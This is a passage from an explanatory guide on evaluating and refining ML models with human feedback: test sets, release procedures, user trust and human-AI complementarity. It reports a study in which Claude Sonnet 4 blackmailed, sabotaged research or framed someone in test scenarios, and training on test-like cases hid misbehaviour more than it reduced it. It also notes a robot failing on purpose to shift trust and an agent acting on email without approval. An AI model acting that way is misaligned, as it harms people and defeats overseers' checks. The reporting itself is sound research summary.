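#### Fresh cases, a locked test and regression cases

The most obvious remedy is a new test set for every round, but this takes a lot of labelling. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of cases needed. Measuring ten successive models to within 5 points, with 95% confidence in all ten results, would take about 12,000 labelled cases. This is a worst-case figure, and comparing two versions on the same cases takes fewer, but it is still far more than the employee can label.

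However, she labels 20 random comments in every batch of 100. If the developers run both versions on those comments before training on them, they get a small fresh test without extra labeling. Twenty comments are too few to confirm a gain of 2 points, but they could still reveal a large failure.

The company also needs a *locked test*, a larger random set that developers use only before a release. Someone outside the development team should keep it and report only whether the update passed. If developers read the individual mistakes, the set becomes development data and the company has to replace it.

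*Regression cases* are past failures that the team has fixed and doesn't want to see again. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that collects them as people revise a language model's instructions. When a user finds a bad output, they write a short reason, the tool generates similar cases for them to label, and all of these stay in the test set for later revisions. In a study, 16 people wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. Passing these cases shows that old faults haven't returned, but it is weak evidence of overall accuracy, as with any set of selected cases.

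### Training on cases like the test

Keeping the test cases themselves out of training isn't always enough. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix a serious fault in its Claude models. The test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 used one of these methods in 22% of cases.

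The researchers generated thousands of situations similar to the test and trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much of this data. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

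Training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice produced an equally good test result with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did best in the broader assessment. Because the training data looked so different from the test, the good score was much better evidence that the model's behaviour had changed in general.

The company could make the same mistake with honest intentions. If developers notice that the test contains many thank-you notes about crashes, and the employee labels 200 more of them, the score will rise even though no test comment entered the training data. The model may be no better at complaints about billing or slow loading. At least one check should therefore use material unlike anything the team has worked on, such as comments from a product it hasn't labelled yet.

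### An acceptance procedure

The company could handle each update as follows.

1. **Set the conditions before training.** Write down the measure, the smallest gain that would matter, and the kinds of case that must not get worse.
2. **Compare the versions on the same fresh cases.** Record wins and losses separately. The employee should also judge a sample of disagreements without knowing which version gave which answer.
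3. **Limit new errors by their cost.** If a new error in a place where users trust the model costs twice as much as an old error, then 130 gains don't make up for 80 losses. For critical cases, set a limit that the company can actually test. If the new version gets all of 59 randomly chosen data-loss reports right, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such reports.
4. **Compare with earlier versions too.** *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes "bio-creep", in which each update is only slightly worse than the last and quality slowly declines. A tolerance of 1 point per update allows a loss of 10 points over ten updates. In the paper's simulations, comparing each update with *all* previously approved versions kept this under control.
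5. **Run the regression cases, then the locked test.** Use the locked test only if the update has passed everything else.
6. **Release the update in a way that the company can reverse.** Give it to some users first, tell them what has changed, and show them examples of new errors as well as improvements. Keep the old model together with its data, instructions and settings, and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. A quick rollback also spares users from learning the new version's errors and then having to unlearn them.
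7. **Work out what the round gained per hour of human work.** Include time spent on labelling, reviewing and checking, and stop when another round would no longer repay it.

One of the practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed had spent two months adjusting instructions before "we just had to settle". A simple calculation can make that decision less arbitrary. Suppose the company receives 3,000 comments a week and each mistake takes someone two minutes to sort out. One point of accuracy then prevents 30 mistakes and saves an hour a week. If a round takes 12 hours of human work, the figures might look like this:

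| Round | Gain in accuracy | Gain per hour of work | Weeks until the round repays its 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 points | 0.25 points | 4 |
| 5 | 1 point | 0.08 points | 12 |
| 6 | 0.3 points | 0.025 points | 40 |

If a new release every three months changes what customers write about, round 5 is barely worth doing and another round like round 6 isn't. The company can't measure gains this small with one batch of fresh comments, so it should pool the results of several rounds before deciding. Mistakes that do much more harm than wasting two minutes, such as missing a report of lost data, would justify more rounds.

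After the company stops, the employee should still label 20 random comments a week, because customers and products will keep changing. If the error rate among those comments rises clearly above its level at the last release, the company should run another round.

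## How giving feedback changes trust

The software company's employee spends much of her week correcting the classifier. This could make her trust it more, because she helped to shape it, or less, because she has seen so many of its errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people who corrected a system trusted it less. Other experiments suggest the opposite, partly because researchers use the word "trust" for different things they measure.

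### Trust, reliance and estimated accuracy

In 2004, Lee and See defined trust in automation as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they use three kinds of measure.

| Measure | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Stated trust | How strongly people agree with statements such as "The system performs reliably", often on a seven-point scale |
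| Estimated accuracy | People's guess at the percentage of answers the system got right |
| Reliance | Whether people accept the system's answers, change their own to match, or choose to use the system at all |

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong answer, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. In an aeroplane-identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample of the American public rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1%, and a sample from the military academy at West Point did so at a rate of 44.4%. Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance in both samples.

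The three measures don't always agree. In a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, many people made forecasts themselves instead of using an algorithm, even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. Asking people about their trust could also change how they behave, but in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) it made little difference to over-reliance, which was 34.8% among people who had to report their trust and 37.2% among those who didn't.

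### Why more trust isn't the goal

*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Suppose the company's classifier gets 48 of 50 comments about the desktop product right (96%), but only 32 of 50 about a new mobile app (64%). An employee who expects it to be right 80% of the time is correct about its overall accuracy, but she trusts it too little on desktop comments and too much on mobile ones.

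People who trust a system too much can miss its errors, and those who trust it too little can abandon it even when it is useful. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off automated alarms they distrusted, and accidents rose. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that considers its partner's trust when planning. The robot sometimes fails on purpose to adjust that trust, because maximising trust doesn't always give the best team performance. A company shouldn't make its classifier fail on purpose, but it can get a similar benefit by telling people where the classifier is weak.

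How much people want to supervise a system also depends on what it is doing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used the same AI agent on five tasks, and their trust differed significantly between tasks, which a single trust score for the whole agent would have hidden. They were comfortable letting the agent proceed on most tasks, but when it handled an email, they wanted to approve an action they couldn't undo, and the agent didn't ask.

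### Correcting a simulated face detector

Honeycutt and colleagues showed 153 online workers 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30. Boxes marked where a system had supposedly found human faces, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand. Every worker saw 18 photographs with errors, either a missed face or a box around something else, but the errors came at different times for different workers.

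| Simulated accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Level | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Falling | 90% | 80% | 70% |

About half of the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from these corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong and expected their answers to go to the researchers afterwards.

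In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the system reported less trust in it and estimated its accuracy to be lower, whether it improved, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers had predicted that trust would rise if the system improved after the corrections and fall if it didn't. The effects were modest. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in stated trust and 3.5% of the variation in the accuracy estimates.

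Participants noticed when the system changed. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change much more positively than those who saw it fall, but the change had no detectable effect on their trust. The researchers didn't measure reliance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have stopped using the system.

### Three experiments from 2026

In the 2020 experiment, everyone who made corrections also believed that the system was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan separated these two factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). In their first experiment, with 107 participants, they kept the system's accuracy at 80%. Some people corrected the boxes and others only marked photographs as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system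 was learning from them and others that their answers were for quality control.

Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure. But the people who were told this were only mildly convinced. On average, they rated the statement that the system used their feedback correctly 4.71 out of 7, so a stronger belief might have had an effect.

| Effect of correcting the boxes on | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people) |
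|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower | Not significant (p = 0.050) |
| Stated trust | Lower | Not significant |
| Judgement of how the system changed over the rounds | Not significant | More negative |

The abstract of the 2026 paper doesn't match these results. Honeycutt and colleagues state there that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That was the result in 2020, but the expanded experiment found no significant effect on either measure, and its system never improved.

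The two experiments conflict less than the table suggests. The test statistic for estimated accuracy in 2026 implies a p-value of about 0.057, and the one for perceived change implies a p-value just under 0.05, so the evidence for each is almost equally strong even though only the second is significant. The 2026 sample was also smaller than the 2020 sample, so the newer experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. However, it isn't an independent check, because two of its four groups were people from the 2020 study. It is therefore plausible that correcting errors lowers trust, but the evidence is weak.

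#### Correcting words instead of boxes

The other two experiments used extracts from computer science and history textbooks. A simple classifier named the subject of each extract and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. One group of participants gave the classifier no feedback. Another corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third also made its own list of the most relevant words. The researchers had given the classifier faults that people could spot, for example by making "hardware" count as evidence for history.

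Neither kind of feedback significantly affected stated trust or estimated accuracy among 144 online workers or 94 computing students. All groups, even people who had heard nothing about updates, came to believe that the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. But all groups thought that the face detector's accuracy had fallen.

The online workers had all read the extracts in the same order, and the later ones might just have looked easier, so the researchers varied the order for the students. The students still thought the classifier had improved. The round accounted for 4.5% of the variation in their accuracy estimates, compared with 16.6% for the online workers. The fixed order may explain part of that difference, but the students may also have differed from the workers in other ways.

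Honeycutt and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because one kind of feedback was more subjective. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, whereas whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact. Choosing the words may feel like teaching the system one's own way of thinking rather than correcting its mistakes.

The tasks also differed in other ways. Everyone in the text experiments saw reasons for the classifier's answers, while people could tell little from the boxes about why the detector had failed. The text rounds had half as many cases, and their errors were probably less obvious. The group that corrected only the subject also doesn't fit the explanation well. An extract's subject has a right answer, so these people were correcting objective errors, yet they didn't trust the classifier significantly less than people who gave no feedback.

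None of these systems learned from the participants. This let the researchers study the act of giving feedback without also changing the system's quality, but it means the experiments can't show how trust develops when a person's corrections fix errors round after round.

### When control makes people use a model more

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They were paid more if their forecasts were accurate. Some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

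| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model, study 1 (288 people) | Share choosing the model, study 2 (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

A change of 2 percentiles makes little difference when the typical error is 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control but cared little about how much they had.

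Being able to adjust a model's forecasts still made people more willing to use it after they saw their results. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to change them. People who had made adjustments also rated the model's performance higher relative to their own.

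These participants changed individual forecasts, and the model never learned from the changes. The employee has similar control when she edits a draft reply before sending it, but labelling comments for the next version gives her no control over the current output. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested both kinds of control and only partly reproduced the benefit of adjusting outputs. Letting people choose the training algorithm also made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining control over outputs and training was no better than either alone.

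Giving feedback to improve a model can also raise people's trust in it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". Some saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Some could correct or confirm the labels, some could name three words that should matter, and the rest couldn't give feedback. The classifier was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

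With the weaker classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, probably because they showed how poor the classifier's reasons were. The drop may have brought trust closer to the classifier's actual accuracy, since it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Users fared worst when they saw explanations but had no way to respond. With the stronger classifier, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect alone. But people who had to name important words without seeing the words the classifier relied on trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation.

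Naming words for the weaker classifier made people trust it more but rate its accuracy lower. Their expectations may explain this. The researchers had told them that the classifier would learn from their feedback after the 20 emails, and they rated it before seeing any result. When they agreed that they "would trust this model", they may have been thinking of the improved version. Honeycutt's participants had less reason to expect improvement, because they saw further rounds of errors after giving feedback.

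In the first experiment, 76% of those who named words thought the classifier would do better on new emails, but so did 47% of those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect it. By contrast, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers often avoided algorithmic advice because they wrongly assumed that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm could learn made people less averse to it.

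Such a message can also lead people to expect too much. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the participants' feedback, naming words raised the weaker classifier's accuracy by 9.7 percentage points but the stronger one's by only 1.4. Someone who had worked hard to improve the stronger classifier would probably have been disappointed.

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) directly tested the effect of teaching a robot interactively and found that it could restore trust as well as build it. This is some further evidence against a general rule that teaching lowers trust. Teaching a robot and watching it try again may feel quite different from repairing 90 photographs.

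### A system that knows when to ask for help

Trust can also rise without teaching. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), 16 engineers and scientists worked with two image classifiers, each on 50 images. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time. One used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence, which is often a poor guide to whether the label is right. The other had an extra neural network that estimated whether the label was right. Either classifier could prompt the person to provide the label, and showed its confidence afterwards.

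| Average results for the first eight participants | Ordinary confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Times people took over when the classifier was right | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Accuracy of person and classifier together | 90% | 95% |

Stated trust was about 34% higher with the trained confidence signal for these participants and about 52% higher for the other eight. Trust also became better calibrated, since under-reliance and over-reliance both fell.

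Neither classifier learned to recognise images from the participants, but the system did adapt to them in deciding when to ask for help. For the first eight people, it asked less readily if they ignored its requests and more readily if they stepped in unasked. It adapted this way with both classifiers, so the difference in trust most likely came from the better confidence signal. The study supports warning people when a model may be wrong, but is not evidence that teaching a model builds trust. All 16 participants had experience with AI and could review the classifier's answer after every image, so people with less experience or who see fewer results might respond differently.

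### What could explain the differences

Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember an error better after taking time to correct it. This would explain why trust fell in the 2020 study even when the system improved, and why believing the system was learning made no difference in the 2026 study. But making a new list of words also takes time, and it didn't lower trust. Nobody tested what the participants remembered, and annoyance at the extra work could have produced the same result.

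If memory is the cause, the company should show the employee the classifier's successes as well as its mistakes. The comments she reviews also aren't typical, which is another reason to show her both. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of random comments but 40% of the ones it is uncertain about. In a batch of 80 uncertain and 20 random comments, she would see 32 + 2 = 34 errors. Even with a perfect memory, she could conclude that the classifier is wrong about a third of the time. The company should tell her the classifier's accuracy on the random comments separately.

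A sense of control is a more plausible explanation for the forecasting experiments than for the face experiments. Dietvorst's participants could immediately change a forecast that affected their pay, while correcting a box in the face experiments changed nothing the participant would use. The company could let support workers fix a wrong label before passing a comment on, and also save the correction for training. Limiting the changes may help. In the third forecasting study, people who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely. This benefit depends on the model being better than the people, as it was here.

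A feeling of control can also be misleading. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who felt in control while writing with an AI assistant because they could reject or edit its suggestions. One noticed that the text had moved away from their original neutral position but didn't mind. The writers could reject an idea but couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. A control that makes people feel better without letting them fix serious errors could lead them to rely too much on a bad model.

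In studies of human teams that Honeycutt and colleagues cite, people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it. The 2020 face experiment is the best test of whether the same is true of machines, and it didn't support the idea, since trust was lower even when accuracy rose after the corrections. But participants saw only a general improvement. The experiment doesn't rule out that showing them how a particular correction fixed a particular kind of error might increase trust.

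*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that showing people what a robot has learned can help them teach it and may increase their trust. After each update, the company could show the employee which of her corrections had worked and which hadn't. It should include cases the update made worse. It should also tell her if her labels won't affect the classifier until next month.

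Trust can also affect the feedback people give. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people choose whether to instruct a robot or evaluate its actions based partly on how much they have come to trust it. A loss of trust could therefore change the training data for the next round.

The company can use the random comments it already labels to check whether trust in the classifier is calibrated. Before showing the results, it can ask the employee to estimate how many of the last 100 random comments the classifier got right, separately for the desktop product and the mobile app. It can also record how often support workers accept wrong labels and reject right ones. If the employee's estimate for the mobile app is too high and workers are accepting many wrong labels there, the company should add a warning to mobile comments.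 If workers keep rechecking desktop comments that the classifier almost always gets right, showing them its record on those comments would be more useful than asking them for more corrections.

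## Whether people and model perform better together

When a development loop succeeds, the result may be a better model, a team that does better than before, or *complementarity*, in which people and model together beat both the people alone and the model alone. People often confuse these results, but a better model is a reason to release the update, while complementarity is a reason to keep a person involved in each decision.

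### A better model without complementarity

Suppose the software company's employee checks every label the classifier gives and has the final say. Working alone, she labels 88% of comments correctly. When she checks the model, she catches 75% of its errors but also overrules 5% of its right answers. For 1,000 comments, the results could look like this:

| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
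| Model right on its own | 800 | 960 |
| Errors she catches | 150 of 200 | 30 of 40 |
| Right answers she overrules | 40 of 800 | 48 of 960 |
| Right together | 910 | 942 |

With the old model, the pair gets 91% right, compared with 88% for her alone and 80% for the model alone. The update raises the model's accuracy to 96% but the pair's only to 94.2%, so the pair now does worse than the model would alone.

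If she catches a share *c* of the model's errors and overrules a share *o* of its right answers, her checking raises accuracy only while the model's own accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *o*). Here that is 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or 93.75%. Each round that improves the model therefore makes it harder for her checking to help, unless she also gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She may get worse at this for a while if the updated model has low compatibility with the old one and makes its errors in cases where she trusts it.

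Her work can still be useful. The model may have reached 96% because of her labels. Her checking introduces 48 errors and removes 30, so the company still gains from it if a removed error costs more than 1.6 times as much as an introduced one.

### The record from one-off decisions

Most experiments on human-AI teams give people advice from a model that doesn't change. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, and a negative number means the team did worse.

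| Team compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Whichever was better alone, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone, where they beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it beat the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

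AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no signs of this bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as the employee does when she labels a comment. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and that gain was based on only 34 results. These findings are mildly encouraging for the company's draft replies.

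Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. One of the pooled studies tested different tasks with the same design and the same AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people got 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. The employee's example offers a simpler explanation, and both could be true. When a model is stronger, people have fewer errors to catch and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

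Models have improved greatly since June 2023, so there are probably now more tasks on which the AI alone outperforms the person alone and the team does worse than the AI alone. No comparable new average exists to confirm this. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, call the evidence for complementarity mixed and highly dependent on context, but they offer a framework for designing teams, not a new pooled estimate.

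The meta-analysis doesn't directly test repeated refinement. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues compared results by task, type of AI, explanations and several other features, but not by whether the model learned from its users or how many rounds they had worked together. In a development loop, an employee's good feedback also improves the model's score when it works alone, which raises the standard that the team has to beat.

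### Editing a teammate's rules

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change the model between rounds. They recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32, mostly engineering students, to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook and deliver soups in the same kitchen. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to each of five agents:

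| Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Editable tree | The person saw the agent's rules and could rewrite them |
| Self-updating tree | The agent trained for five minutes using the person's recent play, and the person then saw its rules |
| Fixed tree, visible | The person saw the rules |
| Fixed tree, hidden | The person saw a pause screen |
| Fixed neural network, hidden | The person saw a pause screen |

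A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the agent is holding an onion, and the answers lead to an action. The trees started with two or three endings, depending on the kitchen. People could expand a tree to up to 16 endings, with no time limit.

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, starting each kitchen with a freshly trained agent. In "Forced Coordination", a barrier separated the players, so they had to pass items across it. In "Optional Collaboration", they could work separately, but a soup with mixed ingredients earned 50 points and a plain one earned 30.

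The neural network was a stronger player from the start. With the simulated partners used in training, the agents had these average scores:

| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

For comparison, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408 in Optional Collaboration, and two that worked separately scored 306.

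Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score over the four rounds. In Forced Coordination, teams with the neural network did significantly better than all four groups with trees, although several people with the editable tree outscored every neural-network team in rounds 3 and 4. In Optional Collaboration, teams with the neural network did significantly better than every tree group except the one with the editable tree, which beat the group with the fixed, visible tree. No group scored close to 408.

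Scores rose significantly between rounds 1 and 4 only in Optional Collaboration, and only for the two trees that could change. In Forced Coordination, scores with the editable tree dropped after round 1 and later recovered. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often get worse before they learn to work together. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the recovery would have continued.

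In Optional Collaboration, editing also improved people's opinion of the agent. They rated working with the editable tree as more fluent than working with the self-updating tree or the hidden fixed one, and about the same as working with the neural network. In Forced Coordination, the ratings didn't differ. Seeing the rules without being able to change them didn't measurably raise scores.

Editing produced a better team than before in one of the two kitchens. The neural network began 88 points ahead in one kitchen and 124 in the other, so its higher scores aren't evidence that opaque agents make better teammates. A fair test of editing would start with two equally strong agents. With ten people per group, a simple comparison of two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the non-significant gap in Optional Collaboration could still be large.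 The experiment also can't show complementarity, because it has no scores for people playing alone, and in Forced Coordination a lone player couldn't finish a soup.

Some people benefited much more from editing than others. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew decision trees improved more, and opinions of the editing interface ranged from good to very poor. A company that wants its support staff to edit an agent's rules should therefore test the interface on support staff rather than its developers.

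### When people and model both learn

In *reciprocal learning*, the person gets better at the task along with the model. *Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the idea and defines it as learning on both sides that improves performance of the shared task. Under this definition, an employee has to learn something about the task, such as what separates a defect from a confusing design, and not only how to phrase corrections so that the model responds.

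Several studies of reciprocal learning use Fusion, a system in which experts and a text classifier repeatedly exchange feedback. *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues, 2021) reports two cybersecurity case studies in which experts improved the classifier over time while refining their own idea of the categories. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes work on forums about drug trafficking and hacking, followed by two experiments that tracked people and models over eight learning cycles. In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025), two experts used this kind of software to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum. Detection became more accurate, and in their diagrams of the subject the experts came to describe professional hackers by their capabilities,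 intent and behaviour.

These are good examples of a loop that improves the definition of the target as well as the model, but they are weak evidence about what caused the improvement. Two experts who read thousands of messages from hackers would probably come to understand hackers better even without software, so a comparison group needs to read the same messages without it. Accuracy is also hard to compare between cycles if the experts changed their categories and nobody regraded the early messages.

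*Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025) reports a larger trial with a control group. In the trial, 127 doctors who were not radiologists labelled chest X-rays over four rounds. Of these, 62 separated normal images from abnormal ones, and the other 65 separated oedema from pneumonia. In each round, a doctor studied seven images from the model's existing training data for 12 seconds each, then labelled 30 new ones, which were used to retrain the model. About half of the doctors saw the seven images with the right answers, and the rest saw them without.

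The two conditions started level. By round 4, the doctors who had seen the answers were more accurate, by 0.77 standard deviations on the easier task and 1.01 on the harder one. Models trained on their labels were also more accurate, by 0.55 and 1.02 standard deviations respectively. The model had already trained on those seven images, so its improvement came from the doctors learning something general from them and applying it to new cases. When Cha replaced the doctors with simulated labellers that also learned, the models didn't improve in this way.

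This supports showing the software company's employee a few settled cases before each batch, such as comments whose cause an engineer has confirmed. But the trial tested doctors and models separately, so although both improved, it doesn't show whether a doctor and a model together would do better than either alone. The model was also a small network that used images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and a stronger one might have improved less.

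People can also guide a search for a solution instead of labelling examples. Holzinger and colleagues (2019) tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Their algorithm simulated ants that lay trails and tend to follow strong ones. Players of a snake-like game steered across the map and made the trails they crossed five times stronger. One tour by a player significantly affected the shortest route the algorithm found, and the researchers concluded that people can improve such a search. They compared the guided algorithm with an unguided version of it. Specialised software can find the shortest route through dozens of cities in seconds, so a team with a real routing problem would need to compare the guided version with the best available program.

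### Letting a formula decide whom to trust

The employee lost accuracy with the updated model because she sometimes overruled it when it was right. A formula can combine their answers instead. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts each team member's confidence as positive for one option and negative for the other, and uses logistic regression on past cases to fit a weight for each member. The formula adds the weighted confidences and converts the total to a probability, as the company's classifier does with its total of word weights.

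Suppose the company's model has a weight of 2 and predicts "fault" with a confidence of 0.2, while the employee has a weight of 1.5 and says "other" with a confidence of 0.9. The total is 0.4 − 1.35 = −0.95, which gives "fault" a probability of 0.28, so the combined answer is "other". If both confidences counted as 1, the probability would be 0.62 and the combined answer would be "fault".

The method requires team members to be right more often when they are more confident, and to make different mistakes. Both conditions held in a test where neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models chose between a real study abstract and a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a human to any team of one, two or three models raised its accuracy. Adding a human to a model also helped more than adding another model. When the researchers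 ignored confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

In tests on noisy photographs, adding a person again improved every team, but weighting by confidence made no difference to teams that included a person. The image classifiers gave high confidence to nearly everything, so their confidence carried little information.

This result looks more hopeful than the meta-analysis, partly because of how the teams worked. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's confidence. In the 2025 study, people answered without seeing the model's answer and a formula then combined the two, so nobody could defer too much or too little. Yáñez and colleagues also deliberately chose cases and models for which the gap between people and machines was small. They acknowledge that a person would have less to add to a much stronger model than Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

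In a development loop, the weights go out of date with every update, so the company would have to refit them on cases it doesn't use for testing. The second condition could also weaken over time. A model trained for many rounds on one employee's labels may start making the same mistakes she does, and then neither can correct the other.

### When the people get worse

The model can also influence the person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and chose "sad" about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers amplified this slight bias, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who worked with the network then became more inclined to answer "sad". The network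 influenced people more than they influenced each other, and participants often didn't realise how much it had affected them. Working with an accurate system improved participants' judgement, so the harm came from the bias and not from using AI as such.

A development loop can repeat this cycle every round. Suppose the company's classifier tends to label complaints about slowness as "other", and the employee gradually accepts that. Her next labels then train the new model to do the same. If she also labels the new test comments, F1 will rise because she and the model now agree, even though both have got worse at finding real defects.

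People can also lose skill through lack of practice. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that using AI without a plan for how people will work with it risks over-reliance that erodes human judgement. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a possible case from Polish endoscopy centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

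The company can look for both problems with *unaided trials*, in which the employee labels random comments without seeing the model's answer. Someone else, such as an engineer who tries to reproduce each problem, has to determine the right answers. Suppose the employee recognises 30 of 40 genuine slowness reports in round 1 but only 22 of 40 in round 4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the company should run more trials before drawing a conclusion. The employee's errors also help to tell the two problems apart, because her new mistakes will mostly match the model's if she has adopted its bias and will be more scattered if she has lost skill.

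### An experiment worth running

A team that wants to know whether its loop produces complementarity needs four sets of scores: people alone, the model alone, people with a fixed model, and people with a model that learns from them. It could run the experiment like this:

1. Randomly assign people to work alone, with the fixed model or with the learning model. Run both versions of the model alone on the same comments.
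2. Use a fresh random batch in every round, with right answers settled by people outside the experiment.
3. Ask both groups that work with a model for the same feedback, but apply it only to the learning model. Otherwise the group with the learning model also gets more practice at spotting errors.
4. Include unaided trials in every round for all three groups.
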